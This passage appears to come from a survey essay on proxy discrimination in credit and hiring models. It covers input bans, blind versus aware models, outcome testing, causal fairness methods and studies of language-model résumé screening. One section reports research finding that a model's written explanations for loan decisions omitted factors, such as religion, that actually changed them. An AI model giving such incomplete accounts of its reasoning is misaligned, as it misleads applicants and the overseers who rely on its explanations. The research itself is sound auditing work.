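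|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude race | Duration, postcode, initial | 86% | 10 points |
| Exclude race and postcode | Duration, initial | 80% | 8.7 points |
| Allow only duration | Duration | 75% | 8.1 points |

Excluding race doesn't change the gap here, which is 10 points with or without race in the model. If postcode is excluded as well, the model starts using the surname initial. The approved list still leaves a gap of 8.1 points, but 7.5 of those come from the effect of loan length itself, which the lender had decided to permit.

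Gillis found a similar pattern when she excluded proxies from the simulated mortgages. Without race as an input, the model still predicted higher risk for minority borrowers than for white ones. Removing the ten inputs most strongly correlated with race narrowed the gap between the groups' median predictions but didn't close it. Some of the narrowing happened because a model with fewer inputs gives everyone more similar predictions.

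Intuition is also an unreliable way to find proxies. Gillis compared how well zip codes and the mortgage variables predicted whether a borrower was Black, and concluded that the mortgage variables did better. However, the AUCs in her text are 0.86 for zip codes and 0.79 for the mortgage variables, which would mean zip codes did better. Either way, a lender that dropped zip codes could still predict race fairly well from the mortgage variables.

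For the approved list, Gillis kept a few traditional inputs, such as income, debt relative to income and the terms of the loan. The predictions were less accurate and closer together. A list like this could also hurt people with little or no credit history. In 2010, about 11% of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had too little history for a standard score. Some of them might get a loan if the lender could see that they paid their rent on time. Gillis also doubts that even traditional credit inputs would pass the Input Accountability Test.

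### When blindness creates a gap

Researchers call a model "aware" if it uses the protected attribute as an input and "blind" if it doesn't. A blind model can create a gap between groups that are equally creditworthy. Suppose two groups are the same size, and ability to repay in each is spread evenly from 40 to 80 on some scale. The lender sees only a score. For group A the score equals the person's ability, but for group B it is 10 points too low, perhaps because it counts mortgage payments and ignores rent. The lender approves anyone whose predicted ability is at least 60.

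A blind model works out as follows:

1. Scores between 40 and 70 are equally common in both groups, so half the people with any such score have that much ability and half have 10 points more. The best prediction is the score plus 5.
2. The lender therefore approves everyone with a score of 55 or more.
3. Group A's scores run from 40 to 80, and 25 of those 40 points are above the cutoff, so the lender approves 62.5% of the group.
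4. Group B's scores run from 30 to 70, and only 15 of those 40 points are above the cutoff, so it approves 37.5%.

An aware model adds 10 points to group B's scores and none to group A's. The lender then approves 50% of each group. It makes the same number of loans as before, but the average ability of approved applicants rises from 69.4 to 70.

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) found that including race as an input could improve both equity and efficiency in a college admissions example. They argue that someone who cares about fairness should still want the most accurate prediction and should adjust only how an institution uses it, for instance by setting different cutoffs for different groups. *Race-Aware Algorithms* adds that removing race or sex from a model can make bias harder to detect.

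Adding the protected attribute does not always narrow a gap. Gillis expects it to widen the gap when the attribute is directly related to the outcome, and says the effect is hard to predict. The remedy in the example is also legally risky in the United States. The lender would require a score of 60 from members of group A and 50 from members of group B, and a court might well call that disparate treatment even though the scores are wrong.

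### Using race only in training

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a compromise. The lender includes race when training the model, so that the model can separate the effect of race from those of the other inputs. The lender then gives everyone the same average value for race when making predictions. They illustrated the method with data from an American programme that identifies unemployed workers likely to need help finding a job. According to their paper, the method can remove proxy effects with less loss of accuracy than banning the contested inputs.

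Suppose the invented lender has dropped postcode and trains a model on duration, surname initial and race. The result is

default risk in % = 6.25 + 15 × (long loan) + 2.5 × (group B),

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if not. The initial gets no weight, because race already accounts for everything it could add. Replacing the last bracket with its average of 0.5 gives

default risk in % = 7.5 + 15 × (long loan).

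The model no longer uses initials as a clue to race. Its predictions are the same as those the lender got by training on postcode and then averaging over it, which met both of Edström and colleagues' requirements.

Even with this method, riverside applicants still get 5 extra points of predicted risk if postcode stays in the model, because that part comes from flooding and not from a link with race. The method also doesn't fix the mismeasured score. Training with group membership would reveal that group B's scores are 10 points too low, but averaging would then add 5 points to everyone's score. The cutoff would be 55 again, and the lender would again approve 62.5% of one group and 37.5% of the other. To correct an error that affects only one group, the lender has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, or find a better measure.

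A lender also needs to know the race of past borrowers to train the model. US law generally bars lenders from collecting that information for loans other than mortgages.

### An audit of a real lender

With the mismeasured score, blindness appears to hurt the disadvantaged group, but a real lender's blind model had the opposite effect. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large American online platform made in 2019. The platform gave them every input to its risk model, but not the risk scores themselves. It had estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and locations, and their gender from their first names.

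Coots and colleagues compared how profitable each group's loans were. If a lender prices loans accurately for risk, they argue, each group's loans should earn about the same return. An unusually high return suggests that the lender charged that group too much. They preferred this to comparing default rates, which can differ even when a lender applies the same standard to everyone. For example, if the invented lender approves every short loan and no long ones, 6.25% of its group A borrowers default, compared with 8.75% of its group B borrowers, because more of group B live by the river.

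To find out why returns differed, they trained a blind model on the platform's inputs and compared it with an aware one.

| Borrowers | Annual return on their loans | Blind model's estimate of their risk | Change in approval rate with the aware model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | Too low | −3 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% | About right | +1 point |
| Men | 8.3% | About right | −0.5 points |
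| Women | 9.1% | Slightly too high | +1.5 points |

Black borrowers therefore paid less than their risk justified, and women paid more. The aware model would raise average interest rates by 0.8 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men. Coots and colleagues present these figures only as an illustration, because using such a model would be illegal.

Coots and colleagues also considered two other explanations. The first was the platform's aim of earning higher returns on riskier loans, but this should have made loans to Black borrowers and men more profitable, not less. The second was that those borrowers were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers, but the differences remained when the researchers estimated what would happen if every approved applicant took the first offer. The evidence for inaccurate risk estimates is less direct, because it comes from a reconstruction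 of the platform's model. It does fit the platform's records, in which Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers who paid the same interest rate.

These results complicate Gillis's argument. If the platform's other inputs had revealed everything useful about race and gender, the blind and aware models would have made the same predictions. Their predictions differed, so leaving the attributes out kept some information out, even with the full set of inputs that a sophisticated lender uses. The difference in overall accuracy was small, with an AUC of 0.665 for the blind model and 0.667 for the aware one.

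The invented lender would see the same pattern if it stopped using postcode. A model that uses only loan duration predicts a 6.9% risk of default for everyone with a short loan, whereas the true averages are 8.75% for group B and 6.25% for group A. If the lender set interest rates by those predictions, it would earn more from group A. A profit test would then suggest that the lender was overcharging group A, even though its only change was to stop using postcode. The test assumes that risk is the only legitimate reason for a difference in price, so it can't be used to decide whether lenders should be barred from using some true information about risk.

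Profit comparisons miss other kinds of unfairness too. Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could turn away minority applicants at random and still earn equal returns on the loans it made. They also use disparate impact law to define discrimination, and the CFPB has since removed disparate impact from its lending rules.

### What input rules are still good for

Input rules are easier to check than other rules because a regulator can check them without any data on race or repayment. Gillis agrees that a ban on a protected attribute is fairly easy to enforce, provided the lender documents its inputs. She also points out that a regulator can test an automated pricing model before the lender uses it to make any loans, so input rules aren't the only rules that can be checked in advance.

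A ban also makes deliberate discrimination harder to carry out and easier to spot, though still possible. Suppose the invented lender's manager wants to charge group B more. With race on file, the manager could add a surcharge for exactly that group. Without race, the best substitute unconnected to default risk is the surname initial. A surcharge on initials from N to Z would miss 20% of group B and apply to 20% of group A. It would be hard to defend, since initials add nothing to a prediction based on duration and postcode.

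The other defence is that refusing to count race against someone treats that person with respect, whatever the effect on approval rates. This may be why many participants in Harrison and colleagues' experiment preferred a bail model that ignored race even when it was less accurate for one group. Gillis accepts that excluding an attribute might be a fair procedure regardless of the results, but replies that a model may still use information about an attribute that was formally excluded. That reply is strong for age, which may affect repayment directly, but weaker for race in the invented town, because race doesn't improve the predictions of a model that has duration and postcode.

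Respect also seems a poor reason to keep using a score known to be 10 points too low for one group. A member of group B with an ability of 62 could reasonably object that the lender ignored her group membership, the one fact that would have made its judgment of her accurate.

### Testing outcomes instead

Gillis proposes that regulators test what a model does. The lender would hand over its finished pricing rule, and the regulator would apply it to a set of hypothetical borrowers and compare the prices for different groups. The regulator could keep the set secret so the lender couldn't tailor its model to it.

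Since groups differ in ways that may justify different prices, Gillis suggests two comparisons. One is between people who are "similarly situated", meaning alike in the ways that should matter. Here is that test applied to four of the invented lender's possible models. The last model uses the two coin tosses that SeqSel wrongly kept, which are harmless separately but reveal race together.

| Inputs to the model | Racial gap in predicted risk among people with the same duration | Gap among people with the same duration and postcode |
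|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0 | 0 |
| Duration and postcode | 2.5 points | 0 |
| Duration and surname initial | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| Duration and both coin tosses | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |

The test catches the surname initial and the coin tosses even if no one suspects them, which is an advantage over checking inputs separately. But its result for postcode depends entirely on whether people with different postcodes count as similarly situated, which Gillis acknowledges is a normative question. The regulator has to make the same decision here as in drawing up the list of admissible variables that Galhotra and colleagues ask for. The 2.5-point gap in the second row equals the effect along the forbidden path through postcode.

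Outcome tests leave lenders more freedom than an approved list does. A lender could use rent payments without adding them to the definition of "similarly situated", as long as using them didn't create too large a gap between groups. But the test protects only against differences between groups. It would pass a model that penalised people for their browser, because browser type is unrelated to race.

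Gillis also compares a new model with the method it replaces. The CFPB reported such a comparison in 2019 for Upstart, an online lender whose model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. Comparing a model with its predecessor avoids condemning it for inequalities it has reduced. But the test is too easy to pass if the old method was bad, so Gillis would raise the baseline over time.

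Rambachan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan go further. They argue that the best regulation would require companies to disclose their algorithms but would not restrict how they train them. They conclude that, with disclosure, algorithms would reduce discrimination compared with leaving every decision to people. This conclusion is about the amount of discrimination, so it doesn't address an applicant's objection to the use of a particular fact about her.

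### Causal questions about a trained model

Gillis has a more basic objection to input rules. Discrimination law depends on causal questions, such as whether race affected a decision or whether a policy caused a disparity, but machine learning finds only correlations. She concludes that "we cannot identify causal relationships" in this setting. Her example is a model that predicts default using the type of phone a borrower owns. Buying a different phone probably wouldn't change anyone's chance of default, so the phone is presumably a clue to something else, such as income.

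Gillis is right that accurate predictions do not show what causes default. But some of the causal questions that matter in law are about the model, and those are easier to answer when a computer program makes the decision than when a loan officer does. A regulator can change the phone type on an application, or have the lender retrain the model without that input, and compare the results. Gillis retrained her simulated lender's model without ten of its inputs. Her experiments show what an input policy causes, at least in the simulation.

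Questions about the world outside the model, such as whether living by the river causes default, are harder to answer. Current causal methods can estimate such effects or select inputs without a complete graph, but only if their assumptions hold, and many also need a list of permitted variables. Gillis's objection is therefore stronger against the loose causal stories that lenders and courts often accept than against causal analysis in general.

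Outcome testing also requires causal knowledge. In Salimi and colleagues' hypothetical college, a department admits people purely on qualifications, which also affect where people apply. A regulator who didn't know about that effect could treat applicants to the same department as similarly situated and wrongly accuse the department of discrimination.

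## How can inputs be disallowed when the input is free text?

Suppose the invented lender replaces its form with a letter from each applicant, which a language model reads and scores. One applicant writes that she has kept the accounts of the Riverside Tenants' Association for six years. This is good evidence that she can manage money, but it also reveals her postcode, which is a clue to her race. SeqSel and the other selectors work by deleting columns, which a letter doesn't have. The lender could delete the sentence, but that would remove the evidence of her bookkeeping as well as the clue to her race.

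Résumés are full of phrases that suggest both a qualification and a trait such as race or gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, give the example of "Robotics Club", which may suggest technical ability and also hints that the applicant is a man. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) builds test résumés by adding awards and roles that suit the profession and also hint at the candidate's race or gender.

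### Redacting the text

Employers often redact names and other explicit identifiers. To test whether the remaining text still reveals ethnicity and gender, Tan and colleagues had a language model write 100 nameless résumés for real job adverts in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups, without changing the qualifications. The models they tested identified ethnicity almost perfectly, with F1 scores of at least 0.925 out of 1, and gender nearly as well. Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity.

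An employer can easily delete a line about languages from a résumé, but a model can still infer the applicant's ethnic or cultural background from other passages. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) gave all 620 of its Australian résumés the same language line and varied only a passage about community involvement and interests. Nine models identified the right background 76% of the time. Their accuracy was 100% when the cues were explicit and between 9% and 69%, depending on the model, when the cues were faint.

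Chen and Xiao found little sign that the models used these guesses, and estimated that any effect shared by the minority groups was less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Tan and colleagues found a more worrying result when they examined which résumés would tie for the top score for each job. On average, the most favoured group reached the top score about 6 percentage points more often than the least favoured group. Chinese men ranked highest overall, and Malay and Indian women lowest. If only the top scorers get interviews, a tiny difference in scores can decide who gets one.

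The design of an audit can also make models look biased when they aren't. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés, some groups appeared to be chosen only 0.39 times as often as the Anglo group. The models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first. When they could also choose a tie, seven of the nine models did so for at least 94% of the pairs, and the disparity disappeared.

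### Telling the model to ignore race or gender

A lender could leave the letter intact and instruct the model to disregard race. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested such instructions on 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The study varied the person's race and gender and compared each answer with the same model's answer when the text mentioned neither. The table gives the average distance between the two answers in log-odds. A distance of 1 means the odds of "yes" differ by a factor of about 2.7.

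| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Don't discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

The three instructions partly reduced the differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people under each one. Every instruction also moved the answers further from those the model would have given without information about race. Instructing a model to ignore race is therefore a poor substitute for removing that information from the input.

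Christian and Mazor had more success when they gave a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of the model and showed the original model the copy's answer. GPT-4.1 and Qwen mostly adopted that answer, and the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. Redaction was easy here because race and gender sat in known slots in a template. When the models were told to ignore race and gender and wrote their own redactions, GPT-4.1 left in gendered pronouns 33% of the time and Qwen 78%. Less direct clues, such as a mention of a tenants' association, would be harder to spot.

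Hiring studies have similar results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that, in a Japanese setting, telling models to disregard gender did not reduce a bias towards women in any of the five tested, whereas deleting the name removed nearly all of it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that models that looked fair in simple tests showed race and gender biases of up to 12% once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture. Its remedy, editing the model's internal representations of race and gender, is closer to deleting a column, but it can remove only the information that researchers have located inside the model.

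### Do a model's stated reasons reveal its inputs?

A language model's explanation of its decision may omit facts that affected it, so a lender may not be able to tell from the explanation which inputs the model used. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such facts in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Their software proposes candidate facts, writes two versions of each application that differ only in one of those facts, and compares the model's decisions. It flags a fact if the effect is statistically significant and the model cites the fact in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

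In one loan application, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, but religion appeared in neither of the model's explanations. The finances were identical in both versions, yet one explanation described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern and the other described them as outweighed by creditworthiness. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

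Some of the flagged facts would never have been columns in a table of applicant data. Two of the seven models approved loans more often when the application had a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English. The method can miss biases because it tests only the facts that the software proposes. It caught 85% of the biases that the researchers secretly planted in a model.

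Asking a model for reasons doesn't reliably make its decisions fairer either. When Tan and colleagues asked models for a short explanation before each score, the average gap between groups in how often they reached the top score rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points, though it fell for some models. A lender that owes an applicant an explanation under EU law should not simply pass on the model's explanation. It can get better evidence by changing a phrase in the letter and running the model again.

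### PopResume

Changing one phrase at a time doesn't show how much of the overall gap between groups comes from their qualifications. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, estimate this using path-specific effects. They needed résumés in which gender, race, education and names go together as they do in the population, so they built 60,884 of them:

1. They sampled employed Americans aged 18 to 44 from a 2023 census survey, which supplied each person's gender, race, age, state and education. The sample covered nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers.
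2. They predicted years of work experience from a long-running household survey, with random variation around the prediction.
3. They drew first names from official records for the person's gender and age, and surnames from records for the person's race.
4. They turned each profile into a résumé using fixed rules, with invented schools and employers.

Yu and colleagues then divided the four mediators into job qualifications (education and experience) and demographic proxies (name and state). Any effect that does not pass through any of them is direct.

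They average over both orders in which the two paths could change, since the order can affect the result. Let S(q, p) be the average score with gender set to male on the direct route, qualifications as they would be for gender q, and proxies as they would be for gender p. With M for male and F for female,

effect through qualifications = ½[S(M, M) − S(F, M)] + ½[S(M, F) − S(F, F)].

The effect through proxies has the same form, with q and p swapped. To estimate these averages, the researchers combine predictions of the score with predictions of each person's gender from the other variables. An error in one set of predictions has little effect on the estimates if the other set is accurate.

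They tested four language models and four vision-language models. The vision-language models read the résumé as an image, with or without a synthetic photo. Each model scored applicants from 0 to 100. Here are four of the results for gender, where a positive number means the model favoured men.

| Model and job | Total effect | Direct | Through qualifications | Through name and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
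| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | −0.03 | −0.88 | 1.63 | −0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accountants | 2.34 | 3.37 | 2.02 | −3.05 |
| InternVL2-8B, construction labourers, no photo | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| InternVL2-8B, construction labourers, photo | 7.16 | 7.36 | 0.19 | −0.39 |

An auditor who compared only total effects would pass GPT-4o-mini, because its opposing direct and indirect effects cancel out. Such cancellation occurred in 6 of the 120 tests. In 53 tests, qualifications and proxies both had significant effects. Only qualifications had a significant effect in 6 tests, and Yu and colleagues say an employer might be able to defend that effect legally. Only proxies did in another 6.

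In 49 of the 80 tests without photos, gender or race had a significant direct effect, although the résumés stated neither. Yu and colleagues call this direct discrimination and suggest that the models inferred the attribute from names or education. But by their own definitions, an effect that passes through the name is indirect. Under the rules for writing the résumés, gender can affect the text only through the name, state, age, education and experience. Its true direct effect should therefore be zero, which makes the 49 significant results hard to interpret.

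The likely cause is the grouping of variables. To keep the estimates stable, the researchers sorted first names into broad categories such as "male-typical" and "neutral", and merged associate's degrees with bachelor's degrees. Differences within a category, including differences in real qualifications, can then show up as a direct effect. The photo results are more convincing because a photo shows gender directly. The direct effect was noticeably larger with photos in 8 of the 20 comparisons.

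Most earlier audits change only the name on a résumé. They miss any effect through the address, and they can't show how a model's weighting of experience affects women if women have worked fewer years on average. But in a name swap the researcher controls the change exactly, so the result doesn't depend on a statistical model of who has which name. An auditor would do well to run both tests, especially as nobody has yet checked PopResume's estimates against models with known biases.

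PopResume also avoids the problem of the bookkeeper's letter, because no line in its résumés is both a qualification and a proxy. Each part of a résumé comes from a variable that the researchers had already classified, and the invented schools give no hint of a student's gender.

### Causally Fair Generation

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) goes beyond measuring effects and tries to remove them from text that a language model writes. Its main example is an analyst who needs fictional applicants to test an employment service. She asks for a story about a 40-year-old woman that includes the woman's education, employment and salary. If the model makes up these facts, it may reproduce stereotypes.

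The method takes the choice of facts away from the model that writes the story:

1. A language model lists which facts the request supplies and which it asks for.
2. The system fits a statistical model to survey data on the real population.
3. It obtains a causal graph, either from a library or from a language model's proposal.
4. The analyst chooses which effects of sex to remove, and the system adjusts the data in causal order. It starts with education, then adjusts employment given education, then salary given both.
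5. The system draws a set of facts from the adjusted data, and the language model writes a story around them.

The analyst can exempt some paths with a business necessity set. Putting education in the set permits every path through education, including sex → education → employment → salary. The direct path from sex to salary and the path through employment alone remain forbidden. If she exempts employment, she would usually exempt education too, because sex affects education and education affects employment. Exempting employment without education requires stronger assumptions to separate the permitted effect from the rest.

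Okanović and colleagues tried this with four language models, three American surveys and one simulated population. When they used the method to remove effects without exemptions, the chosen effect shrank in 169 of 176 comparisons. Removing every effect reduced the average gap between groups in the final outcomes, such as diabetes or a low salary, from 6.6 percentage points to 0.5.

Exemptions worked less well. In the simulated population, women were 9.3 points more likely than men to earn under $50,000. When the researchers exempted education and removed everything else, the gap was 4.2 points. Some of that gap was supposed to remain, but the totals don't show how much. When they tried to remove only the direct effect, which the exemption didn't cover, it fell from 6.7 points to 2.3 instead of to zero.

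The method suits fictional people better than real ones. Suppose a user supplies a real woman's education and asks the system to fill in the rest without any effect of sex. Her education may already reflect such an effect, so the system would have to replace it with an estimate of the education she would have had as a man. An employer who did that to a résumé could no longer claim to be judging the applicant's record.

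### Who decides what a phrase counts as?

Both methods control or measure paths by starting with labelled variables and generating text from them. A lender that receives real letters has to start with the text and extract the variables. It could have a language model fill in a form from each letter, recording facts such as years of bookkeeping, income and existing debts, and have a separate model score only the form. The form would include the applicant's six years of bookkeeping but leave out the name of the association. The lender would then have columns again, and could delete them or label the paths through them.

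The form loses any information it has no field for, such as the fact that the riverside applicant's house is on stilts. The model filling in the form still reads the whole letter, and might credit the same work differently for different people. The lender can check for this by changing "Riverside" to "Hillside" in the letter and seeing whether the completed form changes.

Controlling paths therefore doesn't replace controlling inputs when the input is text, because someone must first turn the text into inputs. After approving every column on its form, a lender can still use path-specific effects to find out how much of the gap between groups passes through each one.

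None of these researchers claims to know which phrases should count as qualifications. Yu and colleagues call their division one plausible choice and say that whether a path is fair is a normative question. Okanović and colleagues let the analyst choose the exemptions, and Arcuschin and colleagues let users separate bias from legitimate reasons. In American hiring, the employer would decide first, subject to the business necessity rule. As with fitness tests, the answer depends on the job. English proficiency is clearly a qualification for a translator, but it is much less clear why it should help someone get a loan.

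Nobody can rule on every phrase in advance, so people have to write general rules, such as "count experience of handling money for any organisation". A language model would probably apply the rule to each letter, making thousands of small decisions about what counts. Those decisions need testing too. If the model credits the treasurer of a chess club with financial experience, it should do the same for the treasurer of a mosque.

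## Are the causal assumptions sound?

Most of the methods described so far start from a causal graph with an arrow out of race. In the lender's graph, the arrow from race to postcode means that if someone intervened to change an applicant's race, her postcode might change too. Some philosophers and statisticians doubt that this claim is meaningful. Even if it is, the lender may have put some arrows in the wrong places.

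### Can race be a cause?

The statistician Paul Holland wrote in 1986 that there is "no causation without manipulation". On his view, a drug can have effects because a researcher can give it to some patients and not to others, but it makes no sense to ask what a loan applicant's race causes, because nobody can assign it to her. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, side with Holland but also describe Judea Pearl's reply that the moon's gravity causes the tides although nobody can move the moon, so a causal claim needs only a hypothetical change in a well-specified model.

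Pearl's reply deals with the practical difficulty. But we can use physics to work out what the tides would do if the moon were somewhere else, while it is much less clear what would follow if a woman who grew up in group B had belonged to group A. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), the usual approach is to consider how a person would have fared if their race "and only their race" had been different.

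Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that such questions rest on a mistake about what races and sexes are. A causal graph assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. Their example is a graph with arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in the resurrection. Modularity would imply that all Catholics could replace Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue while Catholicism stayed what it is today. They object that Mass is part of what Catholicism consists of, as hydrogen is part of water, rather than an effect of it.

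Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex in the Berkeley admissions case. To isolate the direct effect of sex, an analyst imagines men and women applying to the same departments and asks whether the committees would still treat them differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the expectation that maths is "a male-y thing" is part of what being a man or a woman means socially. In a world without that expectation, sex would mean something else, so they doubt that the imagined comparison could show whether Berkeley discriminated in the real world.

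Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex is more than a physical trait. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The officer is irrational and perhaps cruel, but this isn't the kind of wrong that discrimination law singles out, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. Rejecting women is a different kind of wrong because of how society already treats women. They conclude that many of the supposed effects of sex are what make it a category worth protecting.

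This explains well why the law protects some traits and not others. It is less convincing as an objection to every causal test, because a test for whether an employer rejects women doesn't have to explain why rejecting them is wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can imagine changing one feature of one person, for example by imagining a Catholic who never goes to Mass, but they deny that this isolates the effect of Catholicism. Their objection is therefore strongest against claims to have separated race from everything that goes with it, and against thought experiments that rearrange a whole society.

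Suppose that for generations landlords in the invented town allowed group B to rent only by the river, and people there came to treat "riverside" and "group B" as almost the same thing. Living by the river is then arguably part of being in group B. The 2.5 percentage points of default risk attributed to the postcode route came from setting race to B on that route and to A on the route through loan duration, but on the constructivist view no one fits that description.

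We could still interpret the number as the effect of having the same share of each group live by the river, which would reduce the gap in default rates by 2.5 points, from 10 to 7.5. This involves moving people, not changing their race, and Suk and Lyu credit a version of the idea to Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that such comparisons don't necessarily show whether a current practice is discriminatory. They are right, but a lender could still use the result to find out where its gap comes from.

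In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) ask what race would have to be for counterfactual fairness to work. If races don't exist, as racial sceptics believe, there is nothing for a counterfactual to change. If race is a social position created by history and power, as constructivists believe, nobody can change it while holding that history and power fixed. The remaining option is that race is a biological trait, a view they reject as scientifically outdated. They want anyone who uses these counterfactuals to state first what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what is lost by treating it as a variable.

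Counterfactual fairness changes a person's race and everything that descends from it in the causal model, and keeps only the background factors the same. Describing it as keeping everything else about her the same is therefore wrong. A constructivist can still object that growing up in group B shaped the background factors too.

### Changing a signal instead of a person

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing what a decision-maker perceives. In one experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan changed the names on résumés, not anyone's race, to measure racial discrimination by employers. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (Rahmattalabi and Xiang, 2022) builds on this idea and defines fairness as the absence of an effect from a specific change in perceived race or sex at a specific time.

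The kind of change matters because a name and a zip code may affect an employer differently. The timing of the change matters too. Suppose an interviewer gives women unfairly low scores, and the firm then hires strictly by score. Comparing men and women with the same score will show no discrimination, because the discrimination has already affected the scores. Statisticians call this mistake post-treatment bias.

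An analyst studying the invented lender would face the same choice if its staff steered group B towards long loans. If she starts the analysis at the final decision, each applicant already has a loan length, and a lender that treats applicants with the same loan length alike will pass. If she starts it at the first conversation with staff, the steering counts as an effect of perceived race. Starting later gives her more facts to adjust for, but she can no longer detect earlier discrimination.

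This approach fits lawsuits, which usually concern what one institution did. It helps the riverside applicant much less. She already lived by the river when the lender first heard from her, and Rahmattalabi and Xiang treat every fact from before the chosen moment as legitimate to consider. The lender could therefore use her postcode, browser type and surname initial, unless the analyst had named one of them as the signal of race.

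Kasirzadeh and Smart don't accept that perception solves the problem, since people also disagree about what they perceive when they perceive race. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* is more moderate. It accepts that researchers can test for discrimination, but argues that every such test needs a sociological theory of what race is and a moral theory of fair treatment, and studies rarely state either one.

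Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends causal tests that manipulate signals of race. A signal is something a researcher can change that reliably tracks race. Weinberger considers his account compatible with social constructivism, and agrees that whether something counts as a signal for race is partly a sociological and moral question. Suppose an auditor changes "Riverside" to "Hillside" in an applicant's letter and her score rises. The experiment shows that the word affected her score, but to call this an effect of race, the auditor also has to know what the word means to people in the town.

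### Race as a bundle of parts

Another response is to divide race into parts and ask about each separately. Suk and Lyu trace this idea to Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, who in 2016 called race a "bundle of sticks", and apply a similar approach to exam questions. In the 1980s, about 27% more boys than girls correctly answered a question about basketball on the SAT, an American college admissions test. Suk and Lyu ask how a girl would have answered if she had been exposed to sport as boys typically were, rather than if she had been a boy. A researcher could approximate that change in exposure with a short lesson on the rules.

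They also analysed the answers of 2,200 American adults to two maths questions that expressed quantities in words such as "quarter" and "dozen". After adjusting for income, college education and estimated maths ability, they found that vocabulary affected the answers to both questions (p = 0.003 and p = 0.012). This result is more useful to a test writer than a finding that "language background" matters, because she can act on it by rewording the questions.

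Suk and Lyu's method assumes that exposure to sport matches sex perfectly, so that every boy has high exposure and every girl has low exposure. Under this assumption, the effects of exposure and sex have the same formula. The data therefore can't show whether basketball or some other difference between boys and girls explains the gap. Suk and Lyu rule out other explanations by assumption, based on what they know about the question.

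The lender is better placed because race and postcode don't match perfectly, so it can compare people of the same race who live in different postcodes.

The two objections therefore affect the methods differently.

| Method | What someone has to imagine changing | If nobody can set a person's race | If postcode is part of what race is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific effects and justifiable fairness | Race, with some of its supposed effects held fixed | Needs Pearl's reply | Loses its clear meaning |
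| Counterfactual fairness | Race and everything that follows from it | Needs Pearl's reply | Still excludes postcode, but the comparison is unclear |
| SeqSel and FairCFS | Nothing for the tests, but race for the fairness guarantee | The tests still work, but the guarantee needs Pearl's reply | The tests still work, but the guarantee is unclear |
| No proxy discrimination | Postcode | Unaffected | Still measures the effect of postcode |
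| Changing an entry on an application | The entry | Unaffected | Still shows how the model uses the entry |

The last two methods have the soundest causal assumptions because those assumptions concern an input rather than race. But neither method gives a lender a reason to worry about postcode more than browser type. For that, the lender needs to know how the town has treated group B, which is the kind of knowledge Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want analysts to start from.

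### When an arrow is wrong

Suppose the lender sets these doubts aside and applies the rule against unresolved discrimination, with duration as its only approved variable. The rule then allows race to influence the model only through duration. The table shows what this permits under three accounts of the town, which all fit the lender's records equally well.

| What is true in the town | Inputs allowed |
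|---|---|
| The lender's graph is correct | Duration, instalment, browser type |
| Applicants first decide what they can pay each month, and the loan length follows | Duration, browser type |
| The region a family came from explains both its race and its postcode | Duration, instalment, browser type, postcode |

In the second row, the arrow between duration and instalment points the other way. Race now has a path to the instalment that doesn't pass through duration, so the rule forbids using the instalment. Nobody can detect the mistake from the records, because each loan length goes with exactly one instalment.

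In the third row, race and postcode have a common cause that the lender didn't record. Race no longer affects postcode, so the rule allows postcode, even though it predicts race as well as before. SeqSel would still reject postcode, because it tests for statistical association regardless of the direction of the arrows.

A hidden common cause can also distort the size of an effect. Suppose the river never floods, the poorer half of the town lives beside it, and riverside residents miss payments because they are poor. If the lender doesn't record income, its data could look the same as before. The lender would still attribute 2.5 points of the racial gap to postcode, although the true figure would be zero.

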